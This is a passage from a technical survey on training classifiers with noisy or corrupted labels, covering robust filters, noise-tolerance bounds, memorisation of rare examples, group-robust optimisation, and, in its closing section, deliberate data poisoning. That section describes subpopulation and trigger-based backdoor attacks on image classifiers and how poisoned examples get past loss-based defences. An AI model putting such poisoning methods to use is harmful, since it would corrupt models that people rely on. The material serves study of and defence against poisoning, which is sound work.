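6. Otherwise draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores at least that much, and return to step 1.

Step 6 removes each example with probability proportional to its score. When the variance is too large, the bad examples account for most of the total score, so the step removes more bad examples than good ones on average.

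The central assumption is that, at every setting of the parameters, the gradients of the clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the average over the true distribution. The condition on the average holds with enough data, and the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to d. With probability at least 0.9, SEVER then returns parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss is at most of order σ√ε, apart from the training method's own tolerance. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters, and it holds against the strongest adversary described earlier, who inspects the whole sample before replacing a share ε of it.

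For a neural network, parameters with a small gradient can still make a poor model. If the loss is convex, the guarantee also covers the loss itself, which exceeds the best possible by at most order σ√ε times the radius of the parameter region. The guarantee is weaker for logistic regression, the model behind a spam filter that adds up word weights. There the bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1% before any constants, while a filter that gives every message a spam probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69.

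SEVER did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. Instead of following steps 5 and 6, the version tested removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a few rounds. It was compared with five other filters. Four scored examples by input distance, loss, gradient length or distance from the average gradient, and the fifth searched for a good fit among random subsets of the data. The first task was to predict the activity of drug candidates from 410 features, with planted examples that drive a linear model towards predicting zero. With 10% planted, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on the original data. Most of the alternatives did worse than no filter because they removed mainly good examples, which increased the planted share.

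The second task used 4,137 Enron emails, described by 5,116 features. The researchers trained a support vector machine, whose loss is zero for any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. They tried 96 settings of an earlier poisoning algorithm. With 1% of examples planted, the worst test error was 7.3% for SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% for the alternatives, compared with 3% on the original data.

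When 3% of the emails were planted, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%. The error stayed below about 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks the researchers examined, but the other six exposed a weakness of filtering in two rounds. The first fit classified some planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could not detect them. These emails became harmful and detectable only after SEVER had removed other planted emails. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

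The theory does not cover these results, because it needs more examples than parameters and the Enron data have fewer. The results also depend on choosing how many examples to remove based on the true contamination rate, which an analyst would have to guess. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues note the more basic difficulty that real data often vary strongly in a few directions for legitimate reasons. A threshold high enough to tolerate that variation gives an adversary more room to corrupt the data in every direction.

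### Medians of block averages

Median-of-means training divides the data into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages, without scoring individual examples. For example, six measurements split into the blocks (9.8, 9.9), (10.0, 10.1) and (10.2, 50) have block averages of 9.85, 10.05 and 30.1, and the median is 10.05.

A bad example can spoil only its own block, so the median is safe as long as more than half of the blocks are clean. With 50 bad emails among 1,000, guaranteeing this requires at least 101 blocks of about ten emails each. Smaller blocks have noisier averages. With just over 2εn blocks, a clean block's average has a standard deviation of about σ√(2ε), so the method's error in estimating a single mean scales as √ε, as SEVER's does.

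*DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) applies the idea to networks by comparing two sets of parameters. It computes the average difference in loss on each block and uses the block with the median difference for the next update. On 2,597 tissue samples from seven kinds of cancer, with no added errors, it reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a network trained with cross-entropy and 84.4% for a simple regularised logistic regression. The cross-entropy network was therefore a weak baseline.

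### How much malicious noise any method can tolerate

No filter can recover information that the data no longer contain. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study an adversary who supplies each training example with probability ε and knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the state of the learning algorithm. The adversary also has unlimited computing power. Write τ for the error rate one is willing to accept on clean data. For essentially every kind of rule, no algorithm can guarantee an error below τ for all input distributions if ε exceeds

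τ/(1 + τ)

For the argument, suppose two candidate filters disagree only on shop newsletters, which make up 5% of genuine mail. An adversary who controls a share ε of the archive fills that share with wrongly labelled newsletters. Correctly labelled newsletters then make up (1 − ε) × 5% of the archive, and the two kinds are equally common when ε = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The archive would then look the same whichever filter was right, so any algorithm picks the wrong filter, which misclassifies 5% of genuine mail, at least half the time in one of the two cases.

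Random label flips are much less harmful than adversarial noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy under random flips at any rate clearly below one half, whereas in several adversarial models the error cannot fall much below the noise rate.

Efficient algorithms often fall short even of the Kearns–Li limit. The standard test case is the halfspace, a linear classifier with a threshold. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) cites an older slow algorithm that tolerates noise of order τ and an efficient one that tolerates only order τ/d. If all inputs are at least γ from the boundary, an algorithm from *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* tolerates order τγ√log(1/γ). This algorithm does not minimise a convex loss, and the paper also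 proves a limit on the malicious noise that any method that does so can tolerate.

Recent work avoids the limit by restricting the distribution of genuine inputs. The 2024 paper shows how to tolerate a noise rate that stays constant as the target error shrinks, and *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends this to rules that use only a few of many features. This is consistent with Kearns and Li, whose adversary succeeds by outnumbering the genuine examples in a small region where two rules disagree. Suitable assumptions about the inputs can rule out such regions.

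### Flip rates that vary with the input

Massart noise lies between random flips and malicious noise. The inputs are genuine, and the label of each input x is flipped with probability η(x), which never exceeds a bound η below one half. Equivalently, an adversary gains control of each label with probability η and can then choose whether to flip it.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can get close to the lowest possible error on recorded labels, which is the average of η(x), but efficient learning is much harder. Until 2019, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that guaranteed even 49% error for halfspaces with 1% Massart noise and arbitrary inputs. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm whose error is at most η + τ for any chosen τ > 0.

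They also proved that minimising any single convex loss over all the data can fail to produce a classifier even slightly better than guessing. Their algorithm uses a convex loss differently. A misclassified example costs 1 − λ times its distance from the boundary, and a correctly classified one earns λ times its distance. If the classifier disagrees with a share e(x) of the recorded labels at input x, the expected loss there is

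(e(x) − λ) × distance from the boundary

For the correct rule, e(x) is at most η everywhere, so with λ slightly above η its average loss is negative, and so is the minimiser's. This means the minimiser errs less than λ of the time on the examples beyond some distance from its boundary. The algorithm finds that distance, accepts the minimiser's predictions beyond it, and starts again on the remaining inputs. It outputs a list of halfspaces, each used to classify part of the input space.

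The guarantee depends on the worst flip rate, not the average. If users mislabel one rare kind of message 40% of the time and the average error rate is 2%, the theorem guarantees only an error of about 40%, although 2% is possible. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better for arbitrary inputs. The evidence covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does. Newsletters that users misreport 60% of the time fall outside the Massart model.

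Later work reduced the number of examples needed. When inputs lie at least γ from the boundary, the method in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) reaches an error of η + τ with about 1/(τγ)² examples and returns a single halfspace. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) reports that an earlier efficient method needed about 1/(γ⁴τ³). With γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement falls from ten billion examples to one million, while a slow algorithm would need about ten thousand.

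Assumptions about the inputs can lower the error itself. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm that achieves nearly the best possible error when the inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm first tests the data. It accepts with high probability if the assumptions hold, and whenever it accepts, its error is close to the best possible with high probability. It needs a number of examples equal to d raised to a power that grows quickly as η approaches one half.

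### Regression errors chosen without sight of the inputs

In regression, the tolerable share of errors can rise above one half if whoever produces them cannot see the inputs. Let yᵢ = xᵢ·θ + zᵢ, where the errors zᵢ are fixed before the inputs are drawn. A share a of the errors has size at most 1, and the rest may be as large as one likes. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, prove that with standard normal inputs and at least a constant times d/a² examples, Huber's loss gives an estimate whose squared distance from θ is at most of order

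d/(a²n)

If 90% of the responses are corrupted, a is 0.1, and one needs about a hundred times as much data as without corruption. The error still tends to zero as the amount of data grows.

This works because the bad examples' gradients point in random directions and largely cancel. At the true parameters θ, each example's gradient is its input multiplied by a capped function of its error. The inputs are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the errors, so the n gradients add up to a vector with length of order √(dn). The a·n good examples give the loss a curvature of order a·n around θ. Dividing the length by the curvature gives the estimate's distance from θ, which is of order √(d/(a²n)).

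The cancellation would fail for an intercept, because its input is always 1 and errors that tend to have the same sign would push it in one direction. So the version of the theorem for fixed inputs requires errors that are symmetric around zero. It also requires that no small group of examples dominates the inputs, which rules out the order for 100 items. Wrong class labels don't fit the model, because flipping "spam" to "legitimate" changes the label in a direction that depends on the message.

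Once the adversary can see the inputs, a unique answer requires fewer than half of the responses to be bad, and the error generally vanishes only if the bad share does. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* found an exception in 2026. Its adversary sees each input but can corrupt the response there only with probability ε, and the inputs are genuine and normally distributed. With noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible error is of order

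σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e))

where e is about 2.718. Under Huber's contamination model, the second term is simply ε. The paper's method for a single input fits median regression only to examples whose inputs are far from zero. A bad response has a limited effect on the fitted line's height, and dividing that height by a larger input gives a smaller error in the slope. This reverses the usual advice about extreme inputs, and it is safe only because nobody has tampered with them.

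The gain is small. With one input, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second term falls from 0.1 to about 0.033 with a million examples and to 0.021 with a trillion, ignoring constants. With many inputs, the optimal method has to search over all directions. The paper gives strong evidence, again for broad classes of algorithms, that no efficient method beats the order σε that standard robust regression achieves. If the adversary can instead choose which examples to corrupt, up to a fixed total share, even slow methods cannot beat σε.

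### Guarantees compared

In the table, ε is the contamination rate, τ the chosen target error, d the number of parameters and n the number of examples. The bounds leave out constants. Co-teaching is missing because it has no proven guarantee.

| Kind of contamination | Tolerated fraction | What is bounded | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary wrong outputs, iterative trimming (Shen and Sanghavi) | Below an unspecified constant | Distance to the true parameters halves each round, down to a level set by the noise | Linear model; every large subset of inputs well spread; share kept below the clean share |
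| Any ε of the examples replaced after inspection, SEVER | Small ε | Gradient of the true loss, at most σ√ε | Clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction |
| Malicious examples, any algorithm (Kearns and Li) | At most τ/(1 + τ) | Error on clean data, τ | None on the inputs; this is an upper limit |
| Malicious examples, halfspaces (2024 and 2025) | A constant, whatever τ is | Error on clean data, τ | Restrictions on the genuine inputs |
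| Massart noise, efficient algorithms for halfspaces (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos) | Flip rate at most η < 1/2 at every input | Error on recorded labels, η + τ | None on the inputs; a margin γ reduces the data needed to about 1/(τγ)² (2025) |
| Massart noise, halfspaces with a test of the assumptions (2026) | Flip rate at most η < 1/2 at every input | Error on recorded labels, close to the best possible | Normal inputs; very large samples |
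| Regression errors fixed before the inputs, Huber's loss (d'Orsi and colleagues) | Any share 1 − a below one, if n is at least of order d/a² | Squared distance to the true parameters, d/(a²n) | Normal inputs, or well-spread inputs with symmetric errors |
| Responses corrupted with probability ε at each input (2026) | Below a small constant | Distance to the true parameters, σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)); probably only σ(√(d/n) + ε) for efficient algorithms | Genuine, normal inputs |

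## Rare correct examples and consistent mistakes

Robust losses and filters reduce the influence of labels to which the fitted model assigns low probability, on the assumption that most of them are wrong. But the model can also assign low probability to a correct label when the input is rare or hard, and high probability to a wrong label when people make the same mistake many times.

### Why fitting rare examples can improve accuracy

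*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of input. One kind might be a single species of bird photographed from one angle. In image and text data, a few kinds are usually common and very many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. A learner may be unable to label a rare kind correctly until it has seen an example of that kind.

Suppose a filter learns from an archive of n emails that contains exactly one message of some kind. If that kind makes up about 1/n of all mail, learning its label noticeably improves the filter's decisions on future mail. If the kind is a thousand times rarer, learning its label gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell from one example how common its kind is, so if it ignores isolated examples, it loses the useful ones too.

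Let α be the unknown frequency of a kind. Averaged over a prior for α, the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in n examples is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Feldman proves that if a classifier gets m of these isolated examples wrong, its expected error is at least mτ₁ above the lowest any algorithm can achieve. He works out a case with n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each isolated example the classifier gets wrong then adds about 0.47/n to the expected error, and 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common classes, guessing on those examples adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of 15%.

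The result depends on many kinds of examples having frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that if no kind has a frequency in that range, ignoring isolated examples barely increases the error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang searched MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet for memorised labels, which a network predicts after training on the example but usually not after training without it. The images with memorised labels were a mixture of mislabelled images and unusual images with correct labels. Removing them from the training set lowered accuracy significantly. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the network's accuracy on the test image depended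 on having trained on the other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Differentially private training strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites private networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% without privacy, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. Private models' errors are mostly on unusual examples, and accuracy falls most for poorly represented groups. Private training also adds random noise, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

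### Too little evidence or evidence against the label

Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels. Fitting an isolated example is still best if its recorded label is more likely to be correct than any other label, given all the data. The added error from not fitting it is multiplied by the difference between the recorded label's probability of being correct and that of the label predicted instead. With ten classes, 40% uniform noise and no other information about the input, the recorded label is correct with probability 0.6 and each other label with probability 0.044, so the added error falls from 0.47/n to about 0.26/n. If the dataset has many other examples of the same kind, the correct label can be inferred from them, and memorising a wrong label can be harmful.

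A model can therefore give a label a low probability because it has little evidence about the input or because it has strong evidence against the label. Suppose 5% of labels in an archive are flipped at random. Judging from the other mail, an unfamiliar message has a spam probability of 0.1, and its recorded label is "spam". The probability that it really is spam is

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68

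The label is more likely right than wrong, but generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 would reduce its weight to 0.2. With this flip rate, a label is more likely wrong than right only if its probability before it was observed was below 0.05. The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities, and a network can assign high probability to a wrong label when the input is unfamiliar.

According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, training on a mislabelled example or a useful rare one strongly affects the model's prediction for that same example, so measuring this effect does not tell the two apart. The useful ones also improve the prediction on at least one test example, but checking this requires trustworthy test labels.

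### Giving high-loss examples more weight

Researchers who want a model to work well for small groups often give high-loss examples more weight, which is the opposite of what robust estimation does. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the average loss under the worst-case reweighting of the data within set limits. In one common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), the objective is the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses, many of which trimming would discard. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, so a low CVaR protects every group even when group membership isn't recorded.

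*Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first misclassified. The method treats these examples as members of a minority group, as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) explains.

Those misclassified examples can also include some with wrong labels. Suppose 200 of 10,000 emails are of a rare kind, another 300 have wrong labels, and the first model's predictions differ from the recorded labels on all 500. If the second round counts each of these emails twenty times, the rare kind's share of the total weight rises from 2% to 21%, but the mislabeled emails' share also rises, from 3% to 31%.

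*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this weakness in DRO using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, two versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. Removing the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst made both versions accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hardly affected ordinary training but badly damaged DRO, which is clear evidence that DRO is sensitive to label errors. The removal test is weaker evidence, because nobody checked whether the 1,000 records were wrong, and some may have been correct records of unusual cases.

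### DORO

Zhai and colleagues designed DORO to make DRO robust to outliers. It discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 examples with ε = 1% and α = 10%, the CVaR version drops the ten highest losses, averages the next 99 and ignores the other 891. The method relies on mislabeled examples having higher losses than correctly labeled examples from small groups.

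The table shows accuracy in per cent for the worst-off group. The models classify photographs of faces in CelebA by whether the person has blond hair, and online comments in CivilComments by whether they are toxic. The χ² version of DRO weights examples more smoothly than CVaR.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
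| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on DRO in every comparison, although some differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the results. On COMPAS, it was less than half a point better than ordinary training. On CelebA, protecting the worst-off group also lowered average accuracy, from 95.0% with ordinary training to 82.2% with the χ² version of DORO.

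In one set of runs on CelebA, the best value of ε was 0.5%, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. If all the discarded examples had come from that group, it would have lost more than half its members. Zhai and colleagues guarded against poor settings by using validation data with known groups to choose models. Without that information, none of the selection rules they tried worked well.

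They also prove that the worst-off group's average loss on clean data is at most the larger of two numbers, three times the DORO objective and

(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With α = 10% and ε = 1%, this expression is 3.0σ. But a group that makes up a tenth of the data can't have an average loss above σ/√0.1, or 3.2σ, under any method, so the theorem adds little. With the CelebA figures of 0.8% and 0.5%, the theorem's limit is 27σ, while the automatic limit is only 11σ.

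*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also objects that the DORO algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. The paper argues that DORO's assumptions about the loss can give weaker error bounds than those from standard robust statistics.

### Losses that ignore or reverse hard examples

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, start from focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)² so that training concentrates on hard examples. They evaluate two losses that do the reverse, where p is the probability of the recorded label:

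- **Blurry loss** is −p^γ log p. Below p = e^(−1/γ), its slope changes sign and training pushes the probability of the recorded label down. With γ = 0.5, this happens below 0.135.
- **Piecewise-zero loss** is ordinary cross-entropy when p is above a cutoff c, and zero otherwise.

When a correctly labeled example is rare, the blurry loss can push the model away from its label, and the piecewise-zero loss ignores the example until training on other examples raises the label's probability above the cutoff c. On CIFAR-100 the best cutoff was usually 0.02, but an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the piecewise-zero loss would ignore the whole dataset. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore train with cross-entropy for the first epoch.

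They used the trained networks to find planted label errors, not to classify new images. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the method flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset and uniform noise | Cross-entropy | Focal | Generalised cross-entropy | Blurry | Piecewise-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
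| CIFAR-10, 40% | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

The new losses clearly beat cross-entropy at 40% noise but hardly improve on generalised cross-entropy. The comparison also favours the new losses, because the researchers report their results with the best parameter for each dataset and noise rate but left the older losses at their recommended settings. At 10% noise, focal loss did best on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, even though it emphasises hard examples. Pellegrino and colleagues say it did well because it leads to more cautious flagging.

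An F1 score of 0.51 means that about half or more of the flagged labels are in fact correct, or that the method misses about half or more of the errors. Some apparent false alarms were real errors in the original dataset, since the piecewise-zero score rose to 0.590 on test images whose labels people had checked. The experiments do not measure how well the networks classify rare images, so it is unknown how much the new losses reduce accuracy on those images.

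### A group in which most labels are wrong

Consistent errors cause the opposite problem, as with the newsletters that users misreport as spam. Suppose an archive of 10,000 emails contains 500 genuine security alerts from banks. Users mistake 400 of these alerts for phishing and label them "spam", and all other labels are correct. Only 4% of all the labels are wrong, but 80% of the labels on the alerts are wrong.

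The alerts are easy to recognise, so a flexible filter can learn their labels separately. The table shows the spam probability the filter would give the alerts under several methods. Forward correction uses the average error rate for legitimate mail, which is 8% if half of all mail is legitimate.

| Training method | Spam probability for a genuine alert |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or density power loss | 0.80 |
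| Forward correction with the average error rate | 0.78 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error | 1 |
| Extra weight on misclassified examples (factor 20) | 0.17 |

Generalised cross-entropy increases the filter's confidence in the mistake. When the filter assigns an alert a spam probability of 0.99, the alert gets a weight of 0.04 if it is correctly labelled and nearly 1 if it is mislabelled.

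Trimming also removes the wrong examples. If the first fit gives the alerts a spam probability of 0.80, the correctly labelled ones have a loss of 1.61 and the mislabelled ones a loss of 0.22. An analyst who knows the true error rate and trims 4% of the archive removes all 100 correctly labelled alerts first. If the other mail fits well, the next 300 examples removed are mislabelled alerts. The archive's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, but every remaining alert is mislabelled as spam.

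The wrong filter again scores higher when the validation labels contain the same errors. A filter that blocks every alert agrees with 99% of the recorded labels, while one that handles all mail correctly agrees with only 96%.

Only the last method in the table lets the alerts through. The first model's predictions differ from the 100 correct labels, so the method counts each of those labels twenty times, and together they outweigh the 400 wrong ones. But if users had mislabelled only 100 of the 500 alerts, the same method would have counted each of those errors twenty times and blocked the alerts. The labels split four to one in both cases, and the method favours the less common label.

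### Why the data alone cannot settle it

No choice of loss can tell which label is right in such a group from the archive alone. The argument has five premises:

1. Training uses only the inputs and their recorded labels.
2. Two explanations predict exactly the same inputs and recorded labels. Either all the alerts are genuine and users mislabel 80% of them, or 80% are phishing messages that look just like genuine alerts and every label is correct.
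3. Nothing known in advance rules out either explanation.
4. The trained filter depends only on the data and perhaps on random numbers, such as its starting parameters.
5. The two explanations call for different decisions. The filter should let the alerts through under the first and block them under the second.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that training blocks the alerts with the same probability b under either explanation. Blocking is wrong under the first explanation and right under the second, so the error probabilities are b and 1 − b, and at least one of them is one half or more. A different loss can change b but cannot make both error probabilities small. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because the two explanations predict identical data at any sample size.

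In general, with the flip probabilities T_ik(x) defined earlier,

P(recorded label k | x) = Σᵢ T_ik(x) · P(true class i | x)

The data determine only the left-hand side, and many combinations of error rates and true probabilities give the same value. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that label noise cannot in general be distinguished from real overlap between classes. Existing guarantees avoid this ambiguity by restricting the noise, the true probabilities or the model.

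### Assumptions and evidence that can settle it

Premise 3 fails if the analyst knows that fewer than half of the labels at each input are wrong, as the Massart model assumes for two classes. The first explanation is then impossible, and the majority label is right everywhere. With more than two classes, the correct label must be more common than any particular wrong one. Real labels sometimes violate this condition. In Wei and colleagues' human labels for CIFAR-100, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars is wrong.

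Suppose the banks also send 2,000 statements, all labelled correctly, and the filter's only input is the sender's address. It then has to treat statements and alerts alike. Only 16% of the 2,500 messages are labelled "spam", so it lets them all through. This is the right decision if the alerts are genuine, but the same filter would also let through phishing messages with a forged address. Restricting the input this way helps only if messages from the same address really belong to the same class.

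**Repeated annotation.** Several labels for the same message provide information that a single label does not. If all the alerts are genuine and each reader independently mistakes them for phishing 80% of the time, three readers agree on only 52% of the messages. If the messages are a mixture of phishing and genuine alerts and readers label every message correctly, they always agree. But they would also always agree if all the alerts were genuine and every reader mistook the same ones for phishing.

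A majority vote helps only when most readers are right. If three readers are each wrong 80% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 90% of the time. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 labels, voting among three workers reduced the error rate from about 18% to 9%. If the workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the vote would have been wrong only about 6% of the time, so the workers seem to have made some of the same mistakes.

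**Trusted labels.** An expert could contact the banks to check five randomly chosen alerts. If 80% of such messages were phishing, the chance that all five were genuine would be only 0.03%, so finding five genuine alerts would be very strong evidence against the recorded labels. Forward correction then works if it uses the alerts' own error rate, because at that rate a recorded spam share of 80% corresponds to a true spam probability of zero.

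However, the expert has to check emails from the right group. A random sample of 100 emails contains about five alerts, but the expert would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen emails to find five from a group that makes up 0.1% of the archive. A small trusted set can therefore miss the rare groups that robust losses are most likely to harm.

### Experiments with input-dependent and human errors

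Oyen and colleagues calculated how much noise an ideal classifier can tolerate. If wrong labels in each class are spread evenly over s other classes, the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches s/(s + 1). The limit is 50% when each class's errors all go to one other class and 67% when they are split between two. Input-dependent noise has no such safe level, because even a small share of errors can outnumber the correct labels in a region where they are concentrated.

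Label errors are most damaging when inputs that clearly belong to one class get the label of the next most likely class. In simulations with ten classes of points in a plane, such errors reduced accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. In another test, every point was equally likely to get a wrong label, and only the choice of wrong label depended on the input. The effect was then statistically indistinguishable from that of class-dependent noise, so which points were mislabeled mattered more than which wrong labels they got.

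The researchers also tested existing methods on CIFAR-10, moving labels to either of two visually similar classes. For class-dependent noise, the choice depended on the average appearance of the image's class, and for input-dependent noise, it depended on the individual image. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean labels in per cent, first for class-dependent and then for input-dependent noise. CleanLab removes suspect examples, MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and symmetric cross-entropy adds reverse cross-entropy to ordinary loss.

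| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 88.9 / 88.5 | 86.3 / 84.3 | 73.1 / 56.9 |
| MixUp | 90.5 / 89.9 | 86.3 / 78.3 | 64.3 / 53.6 |
| Co-teaching | 88.1 / 87.2 | 71.3 / 67.8 | 43.3 / 35.1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.6 / 87.7 | 82.7 / 77.7 | 42.9 / 33.7 |

Making the noise depend on the input made little difference at 20% noise but lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points at 60%. But when 60% of labels moved to a single class, all four methods did better with input-dependent noise than with class-dependent noise, and MixUp reached 41.8% instead of 12.3%. Class-dependent noise at that rate makes the wrong label more common than the correct one throughout every class, whereas input-dependent noise probably leaves the correct label in the majority for some kinds of image.

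Ordinary training is less accurate on CIFAR-10 with human label errors than with simulated errors that have the same class-to-class rates, but Wei and colleagues found that this gap varies greatly between methods. The table shows each method's accuracy when about 40% of the labels are human errors, and how many percentage points higher its accuracy was with matching simulated errors. The CIFAR-10 labels are the ones used in the stress test. Co-teaching+ is a later version of co-teaching.

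| Method | CIFAR-10, human errors | Difference with simulated errors | CIFAR-100, human errors | Difference with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7 | +9.0 | 55.5 | +1.2 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | +7.1 | 57.0 | −0.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | +2.6 | 57.9 | −0.6 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | +0.3 | 71.1 | +0.7 |

Human labeling errors seem to cause difficulty partly because networks learn them more easily than simulated errors. Networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 made wrong predictions with over 95% confidence more often when the label errors were human than when they were simulated. Wei and colleagues attribute this to annotators making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

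DivideMix, which Junnan Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, almost closes the gap. It identifies suspect examples by their loss, keeps their images for training, and replaces their labels with the networks' predictions. It also trains two networks and blends images, so its treatment of suspect labels is not the only source of its high accuracy. Rare inputs stay in the training set because the method keeps the images, but it still needs the networks' predictions to be better than the recorded labels. On the bank alerts, the 100 correct labels would have the highest losses, and DivideMix would probably replace them with "spam".

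## Deliberate poisoning of training data

Users who mistake bank alerts for phishing add consistent errors to a spam filter's training archive. An attacker who can add messages to the archive can deliberately create errors that are just as consistent, and can choose them so that robust losses don't down-weight them and data filters don't remove them.

### What attackers aim for

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to fail on. An availability attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, and a targeted attack aims at a few specific ones. A subpopulation attack aims at a group of similar inputs, such as all alerts from one bank, and leaves accuracy elsewhere unchanged. A backdoor makes the model fail only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in an email.

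An ordinary accuracy test reveals an availability attack but can easily miss a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipped labels visibly lowered the accuracy of several standard image classifiers. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of images containing the trigger, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Subpopulation attacks are also hard to notice, and they don't require altering inputs after training. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker can only add examples and knows neither the training data nor the model's parameters. In one case, adding 126 examples produced a 74% error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 images and barely changed accuracy on other images. That group may not be typical, because *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that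 vulnerability differs widely between groups.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, no defence works for models whose predictions depend on nearby examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. In a small enough region, planted examples can outnumber genuine ones, which is also how Kearns and Li's adversary succeeds.

### Planted examples that the model learns first

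Loss-based weighting relies on the assumption that the model fits bad examples poorly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption for nine backdoor attacks. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each attack, trained a standard network, and recorded the average cross-entropy loss on poisoned and clean examples. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a cat. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

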